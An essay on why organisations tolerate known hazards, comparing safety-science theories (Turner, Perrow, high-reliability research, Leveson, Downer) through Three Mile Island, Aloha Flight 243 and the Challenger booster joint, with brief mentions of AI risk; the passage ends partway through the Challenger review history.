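# Why well-known hazards are built into complex systems: organisations, technology and AI

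## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Nuclear reactors, airliners, chemical plants and large software systems all contain hazards known to the people who build and run them. Most of the time these hazards cause no accident. After a serious failure, a government or regulator usually appoints an inquiry, which often finds that somebody had described the danger years before in a memo, test report or journal article. Safety science, the field that studies how accidents happen and how to prevent them, has studied this pattern since the 1970s. Toft (1992), in *The Failure of Hindsight*, wrote that one of the most disturbing features of man-made disasters is that people often knew the cause beforehand and did little or nothing about it.

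Artificial intelligence has raised the question again. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew the risks well before Chernobyl, Bhopal, the Space Shuttle Challenger disaster and other catastrophes, but that social, political and economic factors kept them from acting. They think AI developers are repeating the pattern.

*How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook, gives a reason to be cautious about the finding. Cook argues that people who already know the outcome find the earlier warnings more obvious than they were at the time, which psychologists call hindsight bias. So it matters what counts as a hazard and what counts as knowing about one.

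### Hazard and accident

An accident is an unplanned event that results in a loss, such as a death, an injury or serious damage. A hazard is a state or feature of a system that can lead to such a loss, whether or not it has. Both definitions come from system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and management.

A loose carpet on the stairs of a rented house is a hazard, and a tenant's fall on it is an accident. The carpet is a hazard even if nobody falls for ten years. The landlord can remove the hazard by taking up the carpet, or leave it and make a fall less likely by fitting a handrail and a brighter lamp. Unlike bare stairs, the lamp needs upkeep, because someone has to replace it when it burns out. Kroll and colleagues make the same distinction between designing a hazard out and adding controls, and they prefer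 designing it out where possible.

A hazard can also exist when nothing is broken. If a stair light is designed to switch off after thirty seconds, a tenant who needs forty seconds to carry a box upstairs will finish the climb in the dark. An inspector who checked only for faulty parts would miss this hazard.

### Four senses of "known"

A known hazard is one that someone had identified and recorded before the accident. That leaves open who the someone was, and "known" can mean at least four things:

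- Published in the field. Guides to home safety warn about loose stair carpets, though nobody connected with this house need have read one.
- Recorded by someone inside the organisation. The tenant emailed the letting agent about the carpet in March.
- Understood by the person who decides. The landlord has read the email and grasped that the loose edge is on the top step, so that a fall would take in the whole flight.
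- Believed likely enough to act on. The landlord thinks a fall probable enough to pay a carpet fitter this month.

Knowledge of a hazard can stop at any of these points. Kroll and colleagues cite a machine-learning model that American health providers used to identify high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers worried about racial bias, a danger that researchers in the field had documented, but did not recognise it in their own choice of variable. They used each patient's past healthcare costs to measure how ill the patient was. Because Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs.

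Believing a hazard is "likely enough to act on" combines a judgement about how likely it is with a judgement about whether preventing it is worth the cost. A landlord may do nothing because he thinks a fall is almost impossible, or because he expects one sooner or later but decides that the fitter costs too much. An observer cannot tell which from his inaction alone.

Many disputes about disasters arise because people mean different things when they say a hazard was known. Kroll and colleagues write that some people, scattered across NASA's teams and contractors, knew of the fault that destroyed Challenger in 1986. This means only that the knowledge existed inside the organisation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that the case had first looked to her like NASA "continuing to fly despite knowing about the flaws", under reckless managers. That is a much stronger claim,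 about what the people making the decisions understood and believed. Her own research left the weaker claim intact but led her away from the stronger one, towards what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept a departure from its safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong.

The same shift in meaning can occur within a single paper. Kroll and colleagues hold that people knew the hazards behind famous disasters well, but also that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it. These claims are consistent only if "knew" refers to someone, somewhere, and "foreseen" refers to the designers. An old memo found by an inquiry shows that its author knew of the hazard, but not how the recipient interpreted the warning. The evidence for that is in replies, minutes and budgets.

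### Four explanations

One answer puts the cause in the technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents are unavoidable where parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Cook's version bears directly on known hazards. He argues that a complex system always has several flaws, and that backups and skilled staff keep it running anyway. No single flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe, so people treat each one as minor, and it is hard to see beforehand how any of them might contribute to a disaster. On this view, the memo an inquiry finds was one of many, and most of the others described flaws that never hurt anybody. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, goes further. He uses the 1988 fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 to argue that a failure need not imply an error and need not have been foreseeable even in principle.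 He calls such cases "epistemic accidents". If he is right about an accident, there was no known hazard to explain. The weakness of Cook's argument is different. It fits almost any record, because if every system has flaws, every inquiry will find a memo, and finding one does not show whether the warning was specific enough to act on.

The British sociologist Barry Turner looked to organisations instead. In 1976 he compared the public inquiries into three major disasters, and he expanded this work in his 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*. *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) quotes his description of how disasters develop. In the normal state at the start, people share beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions to match. During what Turner called the incubation period, which lasted years in his three cases, events that contradict those beliefs build up unnoticed.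 A precipitating event then exposes what has built up, and the disaster follows immediately, followed by rescue. Finally, the inquiry's recommendations help people adjust their beliefs about the hazard.

Turner gave four groups of reasons why events in the incubation period go unnoticed. People hold rigid beliefs, fix on a "decoy" problem that hides a larger one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information gets lost in complicated situations, sometimes because strangers to the site are involved. Safety rules fall out of date or nobody knows them, so nobody notices when they are broken. People are also reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger even as it emerges.

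Turner limited incubation to events that people failed to perceive or misperceived. If the sole cause was a poor response to a recognised warning, he tended to call the result an accident rather than a disaster. His theory therefore works best for hazards that are on record somewhere in an organisation but that the decision-maker has not heard about or has not understood. It explains less when the decision-maker understood the hazard. Turner partly filled this gap by adding that powerful groups decide which hazards officially count. *Man-made disasters* (Pidgeon and O'Leary, 2000) likewise names blame and organisational politics, along with difficulties with information, as the common barriers to learning from disasters.

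Some data support looking beyond the control room for the causes of failures. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) cites an industry analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants. The analysis listed 387 root causes and attributed 52% of them to human performance and 33% to deficient design. Reason estimates that operators initiated only about 8% of the total, and that most of the rest began in maintenance or in managers' decisions. The figures cannot show whether anyone outside the control room had received a warning and lost it.

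A third explanation is that people judge rare events badly. Reason explains this through feedback. Spending on production brings quick, clear and pleasant results, whereas when spending on safety works, nothing happens. If a hazard has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing an accident in any year, ten years will pass without one about nine times in ten (0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904), so most managers who ignore the hazard will see no accident in a decade. Formal risk analysis can go wrong in a similar way. Kroll and colleagues describe engineers who multiply together a string of small failure probabilities, some of them accepted on the manufacturer's word, and then disregard the tiny product. However, research reviewed by Vaughan found that managers take fewer risks when the stakes are higher, so they seem to have more trouble with the probability of a loss than with its size.

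The last explanation is that decision-makers understand the hazard, weigh the cost of removing it against the risk, and accept the risk. Its best-known form is the "amoral calculator" model, a label that Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) takes from a 1984 work by Robert Kagan and John Scholz. In this model, managers under competitive pressure break the law whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the expected gain. The same reasoning can also explain why they accept hazards that no law forbids. If the model is right, heavier penalties should deter violations, because the expected penalty would exceed the expected gain more often.

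The standard example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), a magazine investigation, accused Ford of waiting eight years to make inexpensive improvements because a cost-benefit analysis showed no profit in them. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) printed the figures from an internal Ford memo. In the memo, the benefits came to $49.5 million, from avoiding 180 burn deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. The costs came to about $137 million, at $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles.

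The memo is weaker evidence about the Pinto than its fame suggests. Its heading refers to a rollover test, not to rear-end collisions, and it covers 12.5 million cars and light trucks, several times the number of Pintos Ford built. The car's safety record is also mixed. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports figures from the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showing 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million Pintos on the road, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. The Pinto did worse than comparable cars in fires after rear-end collisions, with a rate of 2.74 against 2.24, though Schwartz warned against relying on that comparison. The memo does show that a large company was willing to put a price on burn deaths and compare it with the price of a part.

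Vaughan finds the wider evidence for the amoral calculator model thin. Researchers have often assumed the model but seldom tested it, partly because outsiders rarely get to watch managers make such decisions. Gilbert Geis's 1967 study of price-fixing in the electrical industry supports it, quoting executives who said they had known they were breaking the law. But in 1989 Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found signs of a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Public bodies may behave differently from car makers, and some officials may have weighed costs and benefits without writing anything down. Even so, two cases in 17 is weak support for a model meant to describe the normal case.

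### Comparisons that can tell them apart

A single accident rarely shows which of these explanations is right. Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure*, a blog essay, classifies the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion as both a system failure and a behavioural shortcoming. The level gauge on one tower could read no higher than ten feet. Above that, the only warning was an alarm that staff routinely ignored, and the liquid rose past 80 feet to the top of the tower. One reader will see a system whose state its operators could no longer see, another will see an organisation that had grown used to ignoring an alarm, and a third will ask how much a better gauge would have cost.

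Studying more accidents helps less than one might hope. Researchers at the University of Bristol's *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents* project compared the investigation reports on twelve major events and identified common organisational and cultural findings. But Perrow, quoted by Bills and colleagues, called accident investigations "left censored" because they cover only the systems that failed and never the similar ones that did not. Schedule pressure, for example, might be present in all twelve failures and also in every refinery that has run safely for forty years.

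Comparisons help when they hold something fixed. Reason cites a 1983 study by Urban Kjellén of safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise alike. Top management's concern with safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by an effective system for collecting safety information. One could not have predicted that result from the technology alone. Three kinds of comparison are useful for known hazards, and each explanation predicts different results from them.

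| Explanation | One technology, different organisations | One organisation, different components | One hazard, before and after a redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology makes accidents unavoidable | Similar accident rates in the long run | Trouble gathers where parts interact most | The danger moves to another part of the system |
| Organisations lose or discount warnings | Rates vary with how well reports travel | Similar lapses whatever the component | This hazard goes and others keep incubating |
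| People misjudge rare events | Rates vary with recent experience of failure | Frequent faults get repairs and rare ones wait | The redesign comes only after an accident |
| Decision-makers accept the risk | Rates vary with costs and penalties | Cheap repairs go ahead and dear ones wait | The redesign comes when the price or penalty changes |

These are tendencies, and chance can produce the same outcomes as any of them. Serious accidents are so rare that, of two plants with no important differences, one may burn while the other stays safe for decades. It therefore helps to compare what people wrote and spent before an accident as well as the outcomes. Two operators facing the same danger will have left records of their estimates, objections and budget decisions, and these can differ long before either plant has an accident.

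A redesign shows what an alternative cost and when it was available, which the other comparisons do not. If engineers later removed a hazard cheaply, using methods that already existed when the first version went into service, it is hard to argue that the hazard was technically unavoidable. One can then ask who had known of the alternative, and in which of the four senses.

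## Three Mile Island, 1979: unavoidable accident or ignored warning?

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. An engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had given an unusually specific warning thirteen months earlier, describing the mistake the operators would make and the damage it could do. People who blame the technology and people who blame the organisations around it have therefore both used Three Mile Island as an example.

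### What happened in the reactor

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor. This type of reactor heats water in a closed loop, at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure so that the water stays liquid. The hot water heats a second loop, where water boils and the steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure in the first loop. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high.

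Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the second loop stopped. The trouble probably began in the polishers, which clean this water. The official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, found in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) that the polishers had caused repeated problems over the previous 18 months and that nobody had taken effective steps to fix them.

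With no feedwater to carry heat away, the water in the first loop grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose. The relief valve opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6% as much heat as before, enough to wreck the fuel if nothing cooled it. Five seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough that the valve should have closed, but it stuck open for more than two hours while the reactor's cooling water drained out through it.

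A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had shut, but it showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The valve had stuck open at the same plant a year earlier, and the Kemeny Commission found that the light had been added in response.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically, forcing 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the first loop. The operators soon cut this to less than 100 gallons. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

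The operators cut the flow because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. They had been trained never to let it fill completely, since without the cushion of steam they would struggle to control the pressure. Normally a high level in the pressuriser meant that the whole loop had plenty of water. But the pressure had dropped so low that water was boiling in the reactor itself, and the steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the core ran short of water. No instrument in the control room showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam.

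Other readings did point to a leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (about 140°C), and the plant's procedures called for closing a backup valve, the block valve, once that pipe passed 130°F. But the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks with the block valve still open, so the crew was used to it being hot. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

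At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed the block valve. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was, and one operator testified that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and two more hours passed before the crew restored a steady, high flow of water. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. It also estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, and one projection was 0.7 extra cancers among the roughly two million people living within 50 miles.

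### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. As at Three Mile Island, the level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, compared with 97% at Three Mile Island, and the operators shut the block valve after about 20 minutes. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, credits the quick recovery to Mike Derivan, who was on duty and suddenly realised what was happening.

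A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that, if the reactor had been at full power instead of low power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have lost its covering of water. He urged the company to make sure operators received clear instructions. The Kemeny Commission found that his warning "fell between the cracks" and that heeding it could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident.

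Other people had seen the same danger. In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, analysed how the level could rise while pressure fell, and Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978. The company took nine months to reply and never told its other customers about it. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident, and it had not told customers about those failures either.

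Cook's caution that any complex system will produce plenty of old memos applies less here than usual. People in three organisations had described the same hazard and identified the readings that would mislead operators, and operators had already been misled once. However, the inquiry's findings do not show how many equally specific warnings Babcock & Wilcox received about problems that never occurred, so it is hard to know how much this one should have stood out.

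It is also uncertain whether a general notice would have reached the control room in time. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened reports of trouble at other plants, and the reports could take months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. A direct instruction from the supplier to change the emergency procedure would probably have worked better.

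The hazard was also known from published research. The Rasmussen report, a 1974 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, had estimated that small leaks were much more likely than the rupture of a large pipe and could have the same consequences. The NRC nevertheless concentrated on large ruptures when it reviewed plants for licensing. By the time of the accident, American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The Kemeny Commission concluded from the report's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected in that time. If "expected" means an average of one such accident over the period, the chance of at least one was about 63%.

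The hazard was on record in the field, at the supplier and at the regulator, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not heard of it. This is close to what Turner described, where information exists but does not reach the people who need it. The idea that managers weighed the cost and accepted the risk fits less well, because a letter to every customer would have cost Babcock & Wilcox very little, and the inquiry found that the question had been raised but nobody had finished answering it.

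### Perrow's theory

Perrow knew the organisational evidence because he had prepared a paper on it for the presidential inquiry. His 1981 article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, nevertheless described the industry's new training programme, improved equipment and modified design as "useful, if minor, steps". He thought the underlying problem was two properties of the technology, and his 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*, extended the argument to other industries.

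One property is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. For example, operators used the water level in the pressuriser to judge how much water the reactor held, but once water in the core was boiling, a high level was a sign that the reactor held too little.

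The other property is tight coupling, in which a change in one part quickly affects many others. At Three Mile Island, a pump stoppage caused a valve in a different loop to open within seconds. A loosely coupled system has slack. For example, a car factory with a week's supply of doors can keep working while someone mends the door press.

A system with both properties will eventually have what Perrow called a normal accident, or system accident. Downer attributes this to combinations of small faults. Every large plant has blown fuses, stuck valves and hidden warning lights, and engineers reasonably treat each as trivial. Any given combination is very unlikely to cause a disaster, but the number of combinations is enormous. A plant with 10,000 parts has about 167 billion possible sets of three. Suppose, for illustration, that each set had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a disaster in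 a given year. No engineer would investigate any one set, yet the plant could expect a disaster about every six years.

Perrow placed technologies on a grid according to the two properties and argued that each property calls for its own kind of control. When parts interact unexpectedly, no rule book covers the situation, so the people nearest the trouble need the freedom to investigate and act on their own judgement. Everyone has to follow a central plan when trouble spreads fast, because there is no time to investigate and an improvised fix in one place can cause a failure in another.

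| | Predictable (linear) interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams: central control suits them | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, military early warning, space missions: they need central and local control at once |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing: either kind of control works | Universities, research firms: local control suits them |

Perrow argued that organisations in the top right-hand corner cannot fully meet both demands, which limits how much better management can help. Adding backups may make matters worse, because every backup is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that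 society should not build such systems if their accidents would be catastrophic.

### Was it a normal accident?

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, replied that the accident came from an ignored warning and can be explained without appealing to the technology. The sequence of events gives his argument considerable support.

Perrow's account relies on a coincidence of small faults. Downer's summary lists the leaking moisture that stopped the pumps, some closed backup valves, a tag that hid the light for those valves, the faulty relief valve and the misleading indicator. The closed valves kept emergency feedwater from the steam generators, but an operator opened them after eight minutes, and the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it did add to the confusion. The coincidence is smaller if the valves and the tag are left out. Water had leaked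 into the polishers' control system at least twice before, relief valves in this supplier's plants had a history of sticking, and operators in Ohio had already misread the pressuriser.

According to Downer, normal accidents are unpredictable and unlikely to happen again. But Three Mile Island was the second event of its kind in 18 months, and an engineer had predicted it after the first.

The conflict between central control and operator discretion does not seem to have been the obstacle either. A strict central rule against touching the emergency pumps would have saved the core, and so would an operator with the freedom and understanding to distrust the level in the pressuriser. Either kind of control would have worked if the people exercising it had known what the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox knew.

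Perrow's defenders can answer that one preventable accident does not refute a claim about a class of technologies over decades. If the memo had reached every control room, they can argue, the stuck valve would have become a routine nuisance, but some other combination of failures would have confused another crew. The confusion that morning was also real. The plant's superintendent of technical support, who arrived at 4:45 a.m., had never seen a high level in the pressuriser together with low pressure.

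Even the inquiry's members were convinced that an accident like this was "eventually inevitable", but they blamed poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. Such an accident can become avoidable once someone fixes these problems. Perrow's argument depended on the stronger claim that accidents would keep happening even in a well-run plant. Three Mile Island was too badly run to test that claim.

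### Testing the grid against accident records

If Perrow's theory is right, industries in the high-risk corner of his grid should have more accidents than others. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) found that they often do not. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are both in that corner, yet aircraft have a very low accident rate, and when the paper was published nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years. Mining is relatively low on the grid but has always been dangerous.

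They also count oil refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, which Perrow placed in his safest category, and point to their high accident rates. This example is less convincing, because *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) treats the same plants as high-risk systems to which the theory should apply. On that reading, their accidents support Perrow.

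Two sets of researchers can place a refinery in different corners of the grid, which is a problem for the theory. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, reports the criticism that the theory's definitions are imprecise and that it offers no criteria for measuring complexity. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, the grid would be bound to match the accidents he had in mind when he drew it, and only systems he had not looked at could test it.

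Leveson and colleagues also object that the grid compares unlike things. A bakery and a refinery both transform materials, and a bakery's processes may be just as intricate, but a bakery cannot release a cloud of toxic gas. One has to specify the kind of accident before comparing how likely accidents are. They would also classify individual designs rather than whole industries. American nuclear plants resembled one another for political reasons, in their view, and other countries have built reactors differently.

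Frederick Wolf took a more promising approach by comparing plants within one industry, so that their products and dangers were broadly alike. In *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), he studied 70 refineries in the United States from 1993 to 1997. He found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between reliability and the resources available to each refinery, an organisational factor that he associated with coupling. If resources and reliability were unrelated, a relationship at least that strong would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such studies.

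The title claims more than this result supports. A p-value does not show how large the effect was, and a refinery short of resources may differ from other refineries in many ways, such as the age of its equipment. The result is also odd evidence for a theory about technology. If a plant's resources affect how tightly coupled it is, then coupling depends partly on decisions about money, and managers can loosen it. The data from these 70 refineries could therefore also be used to argue that organisations cause accidents.

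### The organisations that seldom fail

Perrow studied accidents. A group of researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, instead studied organisations that ran hazardous operations with few disasters, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualified if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

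Dulac and colleagues list four habits that the researchers credited for this record:

- leaders put both safety and performance first, and everyone agrees on those goals
- a shared "culture of reliability" lets the organisation be centralised and decentralised at the same time
- people learn as much as they can from accidents, incidents and near misses
- staff and equipment have extensive backups

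The second habit counters Perrow's view that an organisation could not combine the two kinds of control. The third was missing between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

Roberts's test is far too easy to pass. Dulac and colleagues point out that one could say a dangerous operation might fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with a fatal accident every day would still avoid failure tens of thousands of times. They prefer accident rates for a given activity over a given time, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is relatively dangerous.

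They also doubt that these organisations were both complex and tightly coupled, the combination Perrow considered dangerous. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them and keep aircraft well apart. These practices are designed to keep the system loosely coupled, so that there is time to correct a mistake. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather with little harm. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing". The operators at Three Mile Island and the engineers who had designed their control panel lacked that knowledge.

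If Dulac and colleagues are right, the safe organisations do not refute Perrow, because they ran the kind of system he expected to be safe. But they show that coupling can be a choice. Two aircraft, for example, can fly a mile apart or ten miles apart, though the wider gap uses more fuel and time.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to settle the argument by studying nuclear weapons, which are plainly hazardous and which military organisations handle under strict discipline. He collected accounts of near misses and argued that backups can add to the complexity that causes trouble. Leveson and colleagues admire the collection but think it can be read as support for either Perrow's view, because the accidents came so close, or the belief in high reliability, because no weapon went off by accident.

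Counting near misses cannot settle this question. It would help to know what stopped each one from becoming an accident. If it was a safety device built for that purpose, the system worked, but if it was a technician who happened to be nearby, the organisation was lucky, as Davis-Besse was to be running at 9% power. Even then, many lucky escapes would show that the weapons were dangerous, but not that no organisation could have made them safer.

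### Reliable parts in an unsafe plant

Leveson and her colleagues think that Perrow and the Berkeley researchers both confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its designers specified, while a system is safe if it does not cause losses. Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with failures, and the Berkeley researchers on people and equipment that perform consistently. Dulac and colleagues note that accidents can also happen when every part is working as specified.

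The indicator light at Three Mile Island was reliable but misleading. It correctly showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the valve was still open. A second light wired the same way would only have made the operators more confident that it was closed. They needed a sensor on the valve itself. The operators were also reliable, and kept the pressuriser from filling as their instructors had taught them. More training in the same rule would have made this mistake more likely.

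This weakens the case for Perrow's pessimism about remedies. Dulac and colleagues agree with him that backups add complexity, but object that he considered few other ways to make a system safer. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that need not affect each other, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug them in the wrong way round. These changes often make a system simpler. Engineers also do not have to predict every sequence of events. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship might sink, and the containment building at Three Mile Island worked although the plant's designers had concentrated on a different kind of accident.

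The argument does not show that designers will choose the simpler system. As Leveson and colleagues acknowledge, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so somebody has to give up some output or money to get one. But the members of the Three Mile Island inquiry agreed that relatively few and inexpensive improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. The architect-engineer, Burns and Roe, had recognised the danger of too many alarms at the design stage, years before anyone wrote a memo about Davis-Besse, and never resolved it.

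### Failures that nobody could have foreseen

Better design still depends on what engineers believe about their materials. Downer calls an accident "epistemic" when it happens because such a belief was false, even though there were good reasons to hold it. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. At 24,000 feet, an eighteen-foot strip of the fuselage tore away, leaving passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. The pilots landed the aircraft, but one flight attendant died and 65 people were injured.

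Investigators traced the failure to the way Boeing had bonded the aluminium sheets of its early 737s. The glue came on a tape that workers had to keep cold until they used it. If the tape was too cold, condensation formed on it and it stuck poorly. If it got too warm, the glue began to set too soon. Where the bond was poor, salt water got between the sheets and corroded them. The sheets separated, which put more load on the rivets, and cracks spread from the rivets.

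Engineers knew that some early 737s were prone to cracking, but they believed that cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. They also believed that a rupture would stay small, because Boeing had divided the skin into panels ten inches square, with "tear straps" around them to redirect a crack. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches, based on an estimate of the damage a broken engine blade might do. A single panel was supposed to flap open and let the air out gently, but over Hawaii the straps did not contain the tear.

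For Downer, the important failure was in the engineers' understanding of how the skin would tear. Tests and theories can never reproduce every condition that an aircraft will meet in service, so engineers have to act on beliefs that might be wrong. He contrasts epistemic accidents with Perrow's normal accidents point by point:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone predict or avoid it? | No | No |
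| Where is it most likely? | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again? | Unlikely | Likely |
| Does it challenge what engineers believed? | Rarely | Yes |
| Can engineers learn from it? | No | Yes |

The causes explain the difference in the third row. A rare combination of small faults may never recur, but a false belief about metal affects every aircraft designed on that belief until an accident exposes the mistake and engineers correct it.

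Flight 243 supports Downer's argument less clearly than he needs. The official investigators criticised Aloha's maintenance programme as "deficient". The airline protested that it had complied with all the regulator's requirements, and Downer suspects that any airline's maintenance would look messy under such close examination. He also notes that few, if any, sanctions followed. But even if Aloha had complied, the cracks were a known hazard, which is why inspectors were supposed to look for them. Downer's case is strongest for the tear straps, and it depends on whether anyone had recorded a reason to doubt them before the roof came off.

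## The Space Shuttles Challenger and Columbia: one organisation, two known faults

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The official inquiry, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who never received the warning, the NASA managers responsible for this joint had discussed its faults for years. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a fault in a different component that it had also tolerated for years.

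### The joint and its seals

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built each booster as a set of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Workers stacked the cases at the launch site, so engineers called the connections between them field joints. The bottom rim of one case, the tang, fitted into a U-shaped groove, the clevis, in the rim of the case below. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed the gap, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. At ignition the pressure was supposed to push the putty towards the O-rings, compress the air behind it and force the first O-ring, the primary, into the gap. If the primary failed, the secondary was meant to seal the joint instead.

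Thiokol had borrowed much of the design from the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring cases pressed together and kept most of the gas away from the single O-ring, but Thiokol's O-rings had only putty in front of them and had to hold back the full pressure. NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but the agency chose it mainly because its bid was the cheapest.

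In 1977 Thiokol tested a motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The tang and clevis bent apart, opening the gap by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 mm), although engineers had expected the pressure to squeeze the joint shut. Because of this "joint rotation", an O-ring had to spring outwards as fast as the gap opened, and the secondary O-ring could lose contact with the metal altogether.

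Thiokol did not think this would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and recommended a new joint. He drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

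### How the reviews accepted the damage

NASA's written requirements called for most shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely if one part failed. The joint met this standard only if the secondary O-ring worked. Engineers had also assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. Both this assumption and the expectation that the secondary O-ring would work proved wrong between 1980 and 1985, but NASA kept flying the shuttle.

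| Date | What engineers knew | What the reviews did |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | The secondary might not seal once pressure passed 40% of its maximum | Listed the joint as having a backup, with this doubt in the text |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring on the second flight | Did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | New tests confirmed that the secondary could fail | Reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the fail-safe requirement |
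| February 1984 | Gas had eroded two primary O-rings on one flight | Accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the primary O-rings on the coldest flight so far | Called it an "acceptable risk" |
| April to July 1985 | A primary O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it six times in a row |

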